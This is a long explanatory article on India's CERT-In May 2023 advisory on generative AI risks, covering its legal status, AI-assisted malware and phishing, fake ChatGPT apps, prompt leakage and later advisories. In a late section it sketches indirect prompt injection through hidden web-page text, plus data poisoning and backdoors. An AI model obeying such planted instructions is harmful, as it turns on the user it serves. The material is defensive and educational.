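# CERT-In's May 2023 advisory on the security risks of generative AI applications

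## What CERT-In published in May 2023 and what force it had

On 10 May 2023 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) published an advisory on the "security implications of AI language based applications". CERT-In is India's national agency for responding to cyber incidents and is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The advisory gave OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing AI and Google's Bard as examples. The fullest press account, Communications Today's *CERT-In warns against misuse of AI-based language apps*, reproduces most of the advisory's lists. It reports that CERT-In acknowledged people were finding the tools useful, warned that threat actors (people or groups that attack computer systems or their users) could use them against individuals and organisations, and recommended precautions. MeitY's *Awareness about Cyber Threats* (2024), a written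 answer to parliament, later confirmed that CERT-In had published the advisory.

CERT-In used the term "AI language-based application" for chatbots and other tools built on large language models. A large language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text or code in response to a prompt, which is the text or files a user gives it. A chatbot lets people use such a model by typing messages in a conversation window, without knowing how to code. The chatbots of early 2023 mostly answered one message at a time. AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions on computers with little human direction, came into wide use later.

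Generative AI was still very new to the public. *ChatGPT and large language models*, written by David C and Paul J for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dated the surge of interest to ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and counted it among the fastest-growing consumer applications ever. The underlying technology was older, since the language model GPT-3 had come out in 2020, but few people outside the field had tried it. In India, Sharma (2023) described Google, Microsoft and Baidu as rivals in an "AI gold rush" in *Generative AI and Large Language Models*. When CERT-In published its advisory, ordinary users had had ChatGPT for about half a year and its competitors for less. There had been little time for a record of real attacks to build up, which may be why CERT-In worded most of its warnings as things attackers "could" or "can" do.

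### What CERT-In may advise and what it may order

CERT-In has operated since 2004. It gained its present legal standing on 27 October 2009, when the central government appointed it under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000, India's main statute on electronic records and computer crime. The legal database Indian Kanoon gives the section's full text on its page *Section 70B in The Information Technology Act, 2000*. Under sub-section (4), CERT-In collects, analyses and circulates information on cyber incidents, forecasts them and raises alerts, takes emergency measures, and coordinates the response to incidents. Under clause (e), it also issues "guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and whitepapers" on security practice and incident reporting.

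According to the Press Information Bureau's official profile, *CERT-In* (2026), the agency handled more than 2.9 million incidents in 2025 and issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories. A vulnerability note describes a flaw in a particular piece of software and how to repair it, so an administrator who does not run that software can ignore it. An advisory is usually broader, warning of a threat or a bad practice and recommending measures that nobody is legally required to follow. A direction is a binding order. The agency's website, at CERT-In's *Advisories*, has separate headings for vulnerability notes, advisories and directions.

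An advisory from CERT-In is not binding. Issuing advisories is one of its functions under sub-section (4) of section 70B, and the section attaches no consequence to ignoring one. Sub-section (6) separately allows CERT-In to "call for information and give direction" to service providers, intermediaries (companies that carry or host other people's data), data centres, companies and "any other person". Sub-section (7) makes it an offence to withhold the information or disobey the direction, but a court can act only on a complaint from an officer whom CERT-In has authorised. A firm that ignored the May 2023 advisory therefore committed no offence under section 70B.

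*India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise says that the advisories MeitY later sent to online platforms are not binding rules under Indian law, though they offer a view of the government's thinking. In the week after CERT-In published its advisory, the Mint column *Ill Advised Advisory* cited the document as a case of officials responding to a new technology with regulation, although it had no regulatory force in law.

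Sub-section (6) allows CERT-In to issue directions for carrying out any of the functions in sub-section (4), and those functions are broad. Read literally, the text would have let CERT-In order at least some of the precautions it recommended. It had issued an order of that kind a year earlier.

### The directions of April 2022

On 28 April 2022 the agency issued CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), which were to take effect 60 days later. Their subject was cyber security in general. The main duties were these:

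- Organisations must report any of 20 listed types of cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it or hearing of it.
- They must keep logs (the running records that computers make of what happens on them) for a rolling 180 days, and hand them over with an incident report or on demand.
- They must set their system clocks by a common standard, so that investigators can put events on different machines in order.
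- They must name a point of contact, and must act or supply information when CERT-In orders them to.
- Data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks must keep customers' names, addresses and other particulars for at least five years after a customer leaves. Cryptocurrency exchanges must keep identity and transaction records for five years.

CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022), published the month after the order, applied the six-hour deadline only to listed incidents that were also serious: severe attacks on public information infrastructure, data breaches and leaks, large-scale or frequent intrusions, and incidents that affect people's safety. An organisation could send what it knew within six hours and the rest later. But CERT-In also stated that the FAQs were not a legal document, so a company that followed this more lenient reading was trusting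 the agency to enforce the order that way.

According to the same explanatory paper, the directions were binding on any entity "whatsoever" in matters of cyber incidents, including foreign firms with Indian customers, but not on individual citizens.

Disobeying CERT-In was a crime, punishable in May 2023 by up to one year in prison, a fine of up to one lakh rupees (100,000 rupees, then about $1,200), or both. CERT-In promised to use the penalty reasonably and only where non-compliance was deliberate. The fine was small for a large company, but parliament soon raised it. MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023) records that the maximum rose a hundredfold, to one crore rupees (10 million), from 30 November 2023. The amending law, the Jan Vishwas Act, was largely meant to decriminalise offences. It replaced prison with a money penalty for several other offences in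 the Information Technology Act, but kept the prison term for disobeying CERT-In. A second Jan Vishwas Act followed in 2026, but TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* does not list the Information Technology Act among the amended statutes.

The 2022 order already covered AI. The twentieth and last type of reportable incident in its annexure is attacks or suspicious activities affecting systems, servers, software or applications "related to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". About six months before ChatGPT appeared, CERT-In explained the entry as attacks meant to make a machine-learning model malfunction, for instance by feeding it deceptive data. The wording looks broad enough to include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator.

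The May 2023 advisory dealt mainly with attacks that use AI or impersonate AI products, rather than attacks on AI systems themselves. A threat actor might ask a chatbot for help with phishing, which means deceiving people by message or website into giving up credentials, money or access. They might also ask it for malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer, or for ransomware, which is malware that locks data until the victim pays. A criminal might also, without using a language model, put up a fake website or app posing as ChatGPT to defraud people looking for the real one or infect their devices.

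The 2022 list also covered the results of these crimes, with entries for malicious code, phishing and fake mobile apps. A company hit by serious ransomware had to report it to CERT-In whether a person or a chatbot had written the code. The advisory did not change these rules. A reminder of the six-hour rule would have been its only item backed by a penalty, but oddly, neither Communications Today nor a second account, by OpenGov Asia, mentions one. CERT-In did suggest that organisations prepare a plan for handling incidents.

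### The advisory from beginning to end

CERT-In opened by saying that the new tools were gaining attention for their usefulness but that threat actors could also use them against individuals and organisations. Before describing attacks in detail, it listed what the tools could do for people who defend computer systems. In Communications Today's account, the list includes both things people were already doing with the applications and things the applications had "the potential" to do.

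People were already using the applications to understand security matters in general, review security events and logs, and interpret malicious code and malware samples. A mid-sized company produces more log entries in a day than anyone could read, such as records of which account signed in, when and from what address. A language model can summarise a batch of these entries or explain a cryptic one. Attackers often disguise what their code does, and an analyst can paste in a fragment and ask what it would do if it ran.

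The potential uses were more technical:

- **Vulnerability scanning** is the search of a system for known weaknesses, such as an outdated program with a published flaw.
- **Translating security code** can mean rewriting a script from one programming language into another so that it runs on a different system. It can also mean turning code into plain English for someone who does not program.
- **Auditing code** means reading a program for mistakes that an attacker could exploit, ideally before anyone installs it.
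- **VAPT** stands, as OpenGov Asia spells out, for vulnerability assessment and penetration testing. Testers first catalogue the weaknesses in a system and then, with the owner's permission, try to break in through them.
- **Integration with SOC and SIEM** would connect a language model to an organisation's standing defences. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for attacks. Security information and event management (SIEM) is the software that gathers logs from across the organisation for that team. The model would help to monitor and review this stream and to generate alerts.

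Neither account reports an example or a figure for any of these, so the list is best read as what CERT-In thought plausible. Several items have counterparts in the next part of the document, which covers malicious uses. Both lists include scanning for weaknesses and, in effect, work with malicious code, which defenders want to understand and attackers want to write. CERT-In was describing abilities that serve both defenders and attackers, so it had little reason to tell people to avoid the technology.

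The recommended measures, in the last part of the advisory, are written for people who will keep using the applications. CERT-In told users not to enter sensitive information such as passwords and financial details, and to check that a web address really belonged to the product it claimed. Neither account includes a recommendation that organisations block ChatGPT or that individuals stop using it.

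The wording of the advisory's measures fits their legal status as advice. Under the 2022 directions, organisations "shall mandatorily" report incidents and enable logs. In the advisory, as Communications Today reproduces it, organisations "may" monitor how their staff use AI applications and "may" prepare an incident response plan. Other items, such as the instruction about sensitive information, are phrased as commands but are still only advice.

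CERT-In addressed this advice to a wider audience than the directions, which did not cover individual users. Much of the practical guidance is for those users. The measures that need an IT department, including content filtering and regular security audits, are for organisations. The advisory mentions developers once, saying that they and users should be educated about the risks of "interacting with AI language models". That phrase suggests programmers who work with the models more than the companies that build them.

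The advisory set no duties for the companies that make generative AI. It mentions OpenAI, Microsoft and Google only through the names of their products. Neither account of the measures says that CERT-In asked the companies to test a model before release, make it refuse requests for malware, or tell the agency when they caught someone misusing it. One item, on ensuring that generated text does not serve illegal or unethical ends, doesn't say who should act on it, and a generous reader could extend it to the makers. In China, by contrast, draft rules from the same spring would have required generative AI firms to submit a security assessment to the authorities before launching a product, as Mint's columnist noted.

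## The threats it named, tested against the evidence

CERT-In listed six malicious uses of AI language-based applications. In three, attackers use AI to write malicious code, produce human-sounding text for scams and misinformation, or turn a request in their own language into good English for phishing. In two others, attackers lure victims with websites and apps that pose as AI products. In the last, AI collects personal data by scraping, which means copying web pages automatically and in bulk.

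### Malicious code

CERT-In's item on code covers most stages of an intrusion. An attacker scans a target for weaknesses and exploits one to get in. The attacker may then gain an administrator's powers from an ordinary account ("privilege escalation") and move from the first machine to others on the network ("lateral movement"). A language model can help at each stage by writing a script or explaining a step, much as it helps programmers with legitimate work.

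Less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, researchers at the security company Check Point had AI write every part of a simple attack and wrote no code themselves (Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen, 2022, *OpwnAI*). ChatGPT produced a phishing email in the name of a hosting company and a macro (a small program inside an Excel file) to download further code. Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, wrote a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands on it. The researchers were professionals who knew what to ask for, and they still had to request better versions, assemble the parts and run them. They conceded that simple precautions would stop the attack.

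Evidence from actual criminals was thinner. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) described three forum threads from December 2022. One member posted an infostealer, a program that finds documents on a computer and sends them to the attacker. Another posted a file-encryption script, said it was his first script, and credited OpenAI's tool with helping him finish it. Someone could have turned the script into ransomware after fixing its errors. The third offered code for a dark-web marketplace, but the code he published only looked up cryptocurrency prices.

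In late January 2023 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future counted about 1,582 references on criminal forums to code from ChatGPT. But most of the malware threads were speculation, according to Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot* (2023), and much of the shared code resembled code already in public circulation, which most antivirus products would probably catch. The two companies were also partly looking at the same people. Both described the infostealer thread, and Recorded Future noticed that the person who started it and the person who posted the encryption script were using the press coverage to build their reputations.

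In March 2023, David C and Paul J told British readers that the risk of an unskilled attacker using a model to produce highly capable malware was low. They thought an expert would find it easier to write complex malware from scratch than to correct a model's attempt. They worried more about an attacker already inside a network who gets stuck and asks a chatbot how to escalate privileges. CERT-In named that use too, but in the same sentence as custom-made ransomware, and did not indicate which was more likely.

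By 2026 the same item, which pictured a criminal asking a chatbot for a script, would have been too mild. On 26 April 2026 CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory, "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks". Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) reports that the agency warned that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 could find unknown flaws in large bodies of software, write the code to exploit them and carry out multi-stage attacks without human help. Lokmat Times' *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid ‘Mythos’ concerns* (2026) adds that such systems could chain several exploits across different platforms. CERT-In told organisations to repair critical flaws within 24 hours.

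Singapore's agency issued a similar warning eleven days earlier. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites reports that these models cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the Singapore agency saw no current signs of such misuse, so it was warning about what the models could do. A month later, CERT-In wrote in its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) that AI could let even untrained people launch sophisticated attacks at scale. David C and Paul J had rated this risk as low three years earlier.

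### Scams, misinformation and phishing

CERT-In gave one concrete example of phishing with AI. A threat actor asks in their native language for a promotional email, a shopping notification or a software update, and gets a well-crafted reply in English.

An attacker who writes poor English can explain in their own language that a shop needs to tell customers about a delayed parcel, and the model returns a short, correct English notice with a subject line and a place for a link. The attacker then inserts a link to a page that collects passwords and sends the notice to a list of addresses. A filter that looks for malicious requests has almost no basis for blocking this one, because shops send such messages every day and the attacker adds the harmful link only after the model has replied.

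The model also removes a familiar warning sign. Recorded Future listed spelling and grammar mistakes, often left by machine translation, among the usual signs of phishing, and found none in the emails it had ChatGPT write. David C and Paul J also expected technically able attackers with weak language skills to benefit, but they were thinking of messages in the target's native language. Their version of the threat fits India better than CERT-In's, since most Indians do not speak English as a first language. In April 2026, CERT-In itself mentioned phishing in multiple languages.

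Criminals did start using generative AI to write malicious emails. Hao, Tran and colleagues studied real examples caught by the security company Barracuda in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025). They couldn't directly observe whether a model had written an email, so they calibrated detection software on messages from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. They estimated that by April 2025 models were generating at least 51% of the spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The AI emails had fewer grammatical errors, and Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) suggests that this helps attackers whose native language differs from their target's. However, the senders' native languages are unknown, so the data are consistent with CERT-In's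 example but don't prove it.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such emails fool people. It covered 7,741 employees of the German university TU Braunschweig, as part of the university's regular phishing training. The researchers searched the web for each email address and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these people, language models running on the researchers' own machines condensed the top search results into a profile and wrote an email to suit it, such as a conference invitation. For another 100, a senior researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email. Everyone else received either a generic password-reset notice written by people or a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

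| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, like the other three figures, it would be 10.4%.)

CERT-In's example was a generic email, and the generic AI email tested here did no better than the human one. This result hardly refutes CERT-In, because the human email came from people who could write a convincing notice, and a criminal with poor English would gain a lot by matching them. The two emails also covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough.

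Personalisation mattered more, though probably less than the headline result suggests. Czybik and colleagues report that personalising with AI almost tripled the click rate. But most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who clicked on them less often than other employees. Among the 600 recipients of generic emails who did have public information, about 6% clicked, and AI personalisation less than doubled that rate. The attacker's expense and time also matter, since an AI email cost about three cents and a human one took an expert seven minutes.

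BIFOLD, a research institute where some of the team work, argues in *AI Goes Phishing* that real attacks would do better, because the staff had been warned and trained and the models were simple. Rates were much higher in an earlier trial. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The trial had only 101 participants, who had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails. The experts also wrote a single text for a whole group, while the AI tailored each message, so the equal click rates do not show that AI matches a human who personalises every email.

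CERT-In listed fake news, misinformation and "deep fake texts" in the same item as scams and gave no example. Recorded Future likewise counted disinformation among the main criminal uses of ChatGPT. The word "deepfake" usually refers to fabricated audio or video, and CERT-In published a separate advisory on these in November 2024.

### Fake AI products

CERT-In warned of applications "impersonating" AI, meaning criminals posing as an AI product. This is a different fraud from using a cloned voice to pose as a company's chief executive.

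Fake AI products were the best-documented threat on the list. Early in 2023 the security company Cyble found a copy of the ChatGPT website whose "Try ChatGPT" button downloaded Lumma, an infostealer. Other pages asked for payment in order to collect card details, and Cyble also found 50 fake Android apps using ChatGPT's name, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Sites and Apps Use ChatGPT as Lure*. The Record describes an unofficial ChatGPT page on social media, with more than 3,500 followers, that mixed links to the fake sites with ordinary posts about AI tools.

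A week before CERT-In's advisory, Meta (2023) reported finding about ten malware families since March that used ChatGPT and similar themes as lures to break into accounts. It had blocked more than 1,000 malicious links with these themes on its platforms. Some of the malware came as browser extensions in official web stores, which criminals promoted through social media and sponsored search results. Several of the extensions did provide ChatGPT alongside the malware, so users who got sensible answers had no reason to suspect the extension.

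CERT-In named websites and apps but not extensions, the newest of these channels. It could also easily have told people that none of the "ChatGPT" phone apps then on offer came from OpenAI, which released its first on 18 May 2023, eight days after the advisory. The general warning has held up well, however, and CERT-In repeated it in March 2025.

### Scraping personal data

CERT-In's last item warned that cybercriminals could use language models to scrape articles, websites, news and posts, and might take personal information "without explicit consent" to "build corpus of text data". This is odd because criminals rarely want a corpus of text. It is companies building language models that want one, and David C and Paul J had described training data as typically scraped from the open internet. The item reads like a privacy complaint about the AI industry, applied to criminals instead.

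The security threat here lies in what an attacker does with the data after collecting it. Recorded Future had already got ChatGPT to write code that copied websites without the owner's permission, which is useful both for collecting data and for building fake login pages. Czybik and colleagues started with only email addresses, found usable material on just over half of a university's staff, and used it to produce the emails that drew a 10% click rate. The automated searches in the trial by Heiding and colleagues gathered accurate and useful information on 88% of participants. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) applies the same idea to public social media data.

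More data did not make attacks more effective, at least with the models used at TU Braunschweig. Among employees with the least public information, 12.7% clicked on the personalised AI email, compared with 6.3% of those with the most. CERT-In never connected scraping with phishing, although that connection is the best reason to list scraping as a security threat.

Indian law mostly did not require consent in May 2023, when the country had no general data protection statute. Rules issued in 2011 under the Information Technology Act required companies to get written consent for "sensitive" personal data, such as passwords, health records and biometrics, but excluded anything freely available in the public domain. The rules did not cover names, job titles or posts on open web pages.

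Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act three months after the advisory. It makes consent the main ground for processing personal data, but section 3 exempts data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. Under the Act, a company may therefore scrape a person's own public posts without consent, but it would need consent, or another ground in the Act, to scrape a phone number that a friend had posted. In May 2026 even this protection had yet to take effect, because the Act's core obligations were not in force, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026). The consent rules also do little to restrain fraudsters, who collect data without asking.

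### Attacks on AI systems, which the list left out

In all six items the victim is a person or an ordinary computer system, never an AI application. (CERT-In dealt with another danger, users leaking secrets through their prompts, only among the safeguards.)

The advisory's main omission is prompt injection. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a web page that contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to recommend a fraudulent site. The model receives the request and the page as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from text to be summarised. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never types anything into the chatbot. The more an application can do, such as reading or sending email, the more damage a hidden instruction can cause.

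CERT-In could have known about prompt injection in May 2023, but it was hardly alone in not dwelling on it. Two months earlier, David C and Paul J had written that language models were "prone to 'injection attacks'", giving the problem only half a sentence in a list of flaws before returning to malware and phishing. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) devoted a whole warning to indirect prompt injection in July 2023, some ten weeks after CERT-In's advisory. The warning's title described the problem as an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications.

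The broader omission, of attacks on AI systems themselves, is harder to excuse. CERT-In already knew about them without help from foreign agencies, because it had made them a reportable incident in April 2022 and had explained how deceptive data could make a model malfunction. Bing AI, one of the three products it named, searched the web to answer questions and so took in text written by strangers. In October 2023, Informatics (2023), the magazine of the Indian government's IT service, explained how attackers could poison the data behind a medical diagnosis system.

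CERT-In filled the gap in March 2025. ThePrint's *Not all AI apps are safe; tech prone to attacks* reports that the new advisory covered several ways of attacking an AI system:

- **Data poisoning** corrupts the training data so that the model learns false patterns.
- **Backdoor attacks** plant a hidden trigger in the model during training.
- **Adversarial attacks** alter an input so that the model makes a wrong prediction.
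- **Model inversion** extracts sensitive information about the training data from the finished model.
- **Prompt injection** hijacks a model's output and bypasses its safeguards.

In ThePrint's account, the definition of prompt injection includes "jailbreaking", where users themselves get a model to break its rules. The account does not mention instructions hidden in a web page or document. The BSI had singled out that case almost two years earlier, and it is the one an ordinary user is least likely to notice. CERT-In's blueprint of May 2026 lists prompt injection alongside insecure AI integrations and the compromise of "AI orchestration pipelines", the software that links models to tools and to one another. In October 2026 the agency published a separate advisory on AI agents.

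## The recommended safeguards and the objection that they were not new

CERT-In recommended about a dozen precautions. Communications Today lists eight items, several of which contain more than one instruction. The news site Karmactive adds watching for malicious code and using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. OpenGov Asia leaves both out, but Mint's columnist also mentions multi-factor authentication, so CERT-In almost certainly recommended it. The press accounts do not match the measures to particular threats, so the right-hand column below is a matter of judgement.

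| Measure | Mainly for | Threat it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a web address belongs to the AI product it names | Individuals | Fake AI websites |
| Avoid suspicious links | Individuals | Phishing, malware |
| Submit no login credentials, financial information or "copyright data" | Individuals | Leakage through prompts |
| Turn on multi-factor authentication | Both | Stolen passwords |
| Teach users and developers about the risks | Organisations | Phishing, fake products, leakage |
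| Filter and moderate content | Organisations | Malicious links, misinformation |
| Audit systems regularly | Organisations | Break-ins, with or without AI-written code |
| Watch for malicious code | Organisations | Malware |
| Monitor how staff use AI applications | Organisations | Leakage, misuse by insiders |
| Prepare an incident response plan | Organisations | Any attack that succeeds |

Two more items are too vague to classify: putting "appropriate controls" on data and preventing illegal or unethical use of generated text.

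Scraping is the only threat on CERT-In's list for which the advisory recommends no safeguard. CERT-In could have suggested that people post less about themselves, or that organisations publish fewer staff details on their websites, since personalised phishing depends on that information.

The advice on phishing has a less obvious weakness. It tells people to avoid suspicious links, but AI removes the bad English that often made people suspicious. It would have been more useful to tell people to check an unexpected request another way, for instance by ringing the supplier on a number they already had.

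Multi-factor authentication helps someone who has typed a password into a fake ChatGPT page, because the thief still lacks the code. It helps less against infostealers, because many of them also copy the browser's record that the user has already logged in. CERT-In may have recommended it for another reason. According to Mint's columnist, it was meant to stop AI applications from directly accessing user accounts, though that is an odd concern to have about the chatbots of early 2023.

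### How a prompt leaves the user's control

The advisory's most specific recommendation is to keep sensitive information out of prompts, yet its list of threats omits the danger this is meant to prevent. That danger exists even without an attacker, because text pasted into a chatbot goes to the company that runs it, and the user then depends on that company's storage, staff and security.

The company usually stores the conversation so that the user can return to it. Employees or contractors may read some conversations to look for abuse or judge the quality of the answers. The company may also train later models on the text. OpenAI did so in May 2023 and therefore warned users not to upload anything confidential, as Fortune (2023) reported. A model can reproduce fragments of its training text, although a passage pasted once is much less likely to resurface than one that appears all over the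 web. A break-in or a mistake can also expose the stored conversations.

The best-known case of early 2023 involved Samsung's staff. One employee pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting so that it could write the minutes, according to an earlier Fortune report (2023). On 1 May Samsung told one of its biggest divisions to stop using such tools, a ban it later called temporary. The company worried in its memo that text on outside servers would be hard to retrieve or delete and might reach other users (The Japan Times, 2023). The reports mention no outsider who obtained the code, so Samsung's only certain loss was control over who held it.

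Before the advisory, on 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. OpenAI traced the bug to the software that fetched recently used data, in which many requests shared a pool of connections. If the system cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed on the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually this only caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the expected type and appeared on the wrong person's screen. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data someone else actually saw was extremely low.

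A much larger exposure came to light in early 2026. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that Chat & Ask AI, a popular app in both Google's and Apple's stores, had misconfigured the Google platform that stored its data. An independent researcher reported being able to access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, some of them about suicide or illegal acts. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) explains that the app was a "wrapper", which passes its users' messages to models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The failure was in the wrapper company's database, so OpenAI's privacy terms would not have told users how the company protected their messages.

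CERT-In's instruction protects against all of this, because a company can't store, read, train on or lose information that users don't enter. The examples are less well chosen. "Copyright data" covers Samsung's source code, but also nearly every email and news article, and few people would stop pasting those. The examples omit medical records, identity numbers and other people's personal details, though "any sensitive information" presumably includes them.

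Large employers had already acted when CERT-In issued its advisory. Amazon warned its staff in January 2023, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned ChatGPT by May. The instruction mattered more to people who had no employer policy to follow.

### Monitoring makes a second copy

For organisations, the measure most directly relevant to leakage is continuous monitoring of how staff use AI applications. Such monitoring can detect leaks. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* relays officials' account that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the US government's civilian cyber agency, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The uploads set off internal security alerts and led to a review by the parent department, but the alerts did not keep the documents from reaching OpenAI. A US senator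 later wrote to Gottumukkala about the reports (Grassley, 2026).

Monitoring also creates a risk that press accounts of the advisory don't mention. An organisation has to capture prompts to inspect them, and if it keeps them, it builds a second store of the text it was trying to protect. That store will also include employees' private questions. An intruder who found it would have all this material in one place, with employees' names attached.

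An organisation can reduce the danger by using software that blocks messages containing patterns such as card numbers and records only that it blocked them, or by deleting captured text after a few days. CERT-In's 2022 directions complicate deletion a little because they require organisations to keep system logs for 180 days, and a cautious company might count its record of prompts as such a log.

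CERT-In's blueprint of May 2026 is more complete on this point. Its section on adopting AI recommends that organisations restrict uploads of sensitive information to public AI services, write acceptable-use policies, look for AI tools that staff use without permission, and set rules for retention and deletion. It also recommends audit logs but does not specify how much of a prompt a log should contain.

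### An accountant looks for a chatbot

An accountant in a three-person firm who read about the advisory in May 2023 and searched for ChatGPT to try it would have found a page of results, some of them advertisements. CERT-In's advice to verify the address was right for her situation, but to follow it she had to know the real address, which the press accounts of the advisory don't give. Guessing could have misled her. The genuine site was then a "chat" page under OpenAI's own domain, so a fraudulent address containing the full word "ChatGPT" might have looked more convincing.

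Next she looks for an app to install. Avoiding suspicious links protects her from a file on an unknown website, but a wrapper in an official store raises no suspicion and works as advertised. None of the 2023 measures would have steered her away from an app like Chat & Ask AI. CERT-In's April 2026 advisory came closer. Its separate list for small firms includes avoiding "unverified AI tools", according to Dhanam's *AI cyber threat alert*, but a firm of three can't easily work out who is supposed to verify them, or how.

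Then she opens a client's ledger and is about to paste it in. Under the advisory, she clearly should not submit it, because it is financial information. The advisory is most useful to her at this step, and its guidance would apply even if she had installed the wrong app.

But her work is almost entirely financial information, so following the rule literally would leave her little use for the chatbot. She could ask it for a spreadsheet formula using invented figures, or look for a setting that turns off training or a business account with a contract about data. Replacing the client's name might be enough for some questions but not others, because a distinctive set of transactions can identify a business on its own. CERT-In gave no guidance on these choices. Its March 2025 advisory was stricter and simpler, advising people against using online AI tools for sensitive professional work, as ThePrint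 reported.

If she has already pasted the ledger, she needs the incident response plan. For a small firm, this could be half a page with four steps: deleting the conversation, asking the AI company to erase its copy, changing any password in the text, and telling the client. CERT-In recommended having a plan and "the set of activities" to follow, but did not name any activities. Following its advice on audits and continuous monitoring would require an IT department, which her firm does not have.

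### The objection in Mint

The columnist who writes as Ex Machina in Mint found the advisory "utterly bland and meaningless". The argument has four premises:

1. CERT-In did not name a single new risk.
2. Its measures were ordinary practice for any company that took security seriously.
3. Empty advisories lower people's faith in an agency they turn to when someone hacks them.
4. Regulators should wait until they understand a technology before responding to it.

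The columnist is nearly right that the risks were not new, since criminals had been phishing, writing malware and faking websites for decades. But the columnist's summary of the safeguards omits the best counterexample, the instruction about sensitive prompts. Even that danger had precedents, since office workers had long pasted confidential text into free online translators, but chatbots made this more tempting because their answers improve as the user supplies more detail.

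The columnist concluded from the lack of new risks in the advisory that generative AI "does nothing more than give bad actors a new tool". This was false in May 2023, because generative AI had already introduced a new risk, prompt injection. The column does not mention prompt injection, but CERT-In's failure to warn of it would have been a better complaint.

The columnist's objection to the measures holds for well-run companies, but CERT-In was also writing for individuals and for firms like the accountant's, and millions of people were using these tools for the first time. Someone who has learned to distrust emails from a bank won't necessarily distrust a page that offers a free chatbot, especially when the real product is six months old and few people know what it should look like. The columnist reports giving people the same advice "all the time", which suggests that they still need it.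 Repeating advice is most useful when it is applied to the new situation, and CERT-In did this only in part. It told readers that criminals were imitating AI products, but apparently not how to find the genuine ones.

The columnist offers no evidence for the loss of trust. People who open a few empty notices could plausibly skip the next one, and CERT-In, which published more than one advisory a week in 2025, should worry about that. But silence could also have damaged its reputation, because fake ChatGPT sites were already infecting people's computers.

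There is a good case for waiting when the alternative is a law, because a badly drafted law can forbid useful things and take years to repeal. The advisory forbade nothing, and CERT-In was free to improve it later, as it did. The advisory was therefore consistent with the minister's assurance, which the columnist had welcomed, that no AI law was planned. The columnist used "regulation" loosely, and the same column counted blog posts by US officials among regulators' responses to AI.

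Others also gave early advice on generative AI. David C and Paul J had done so in Britain two months before CERT-In, and CERT-EU, CERT-In's counterpart for the European Union's institutions, used ChatGPT to draft parts of its own guidance as a demonstration.

Wanting the agency to wait is also in some tension with finding its advice too familiar. An agency that doesn't yet understand a technology can safely recommend precautions it knows to work, and these will be familiar. The columnist can't reply that the agency should therefore have said nothing without dropping the complaint on behalf of readers who came "looking for advice".

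Advisories can gain force without any change in the law, and the columnist's instinct about this looks better with time. Khaitan & Co wrote of the April 2026 advisory that preparing for AI incidents was increasingly "a baseline compliance expectation" against which others may judge an organisation. A company that suffers a breach might then have to explain to a regulator or client why it ignored published advice. However, law firms have a commercial interest in telling clients this. The 2026 advisory was also far more demanding than the 2023 one, which would be hard to hold anyone to because its wording was optional.

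### Old weaknesses and new intruders

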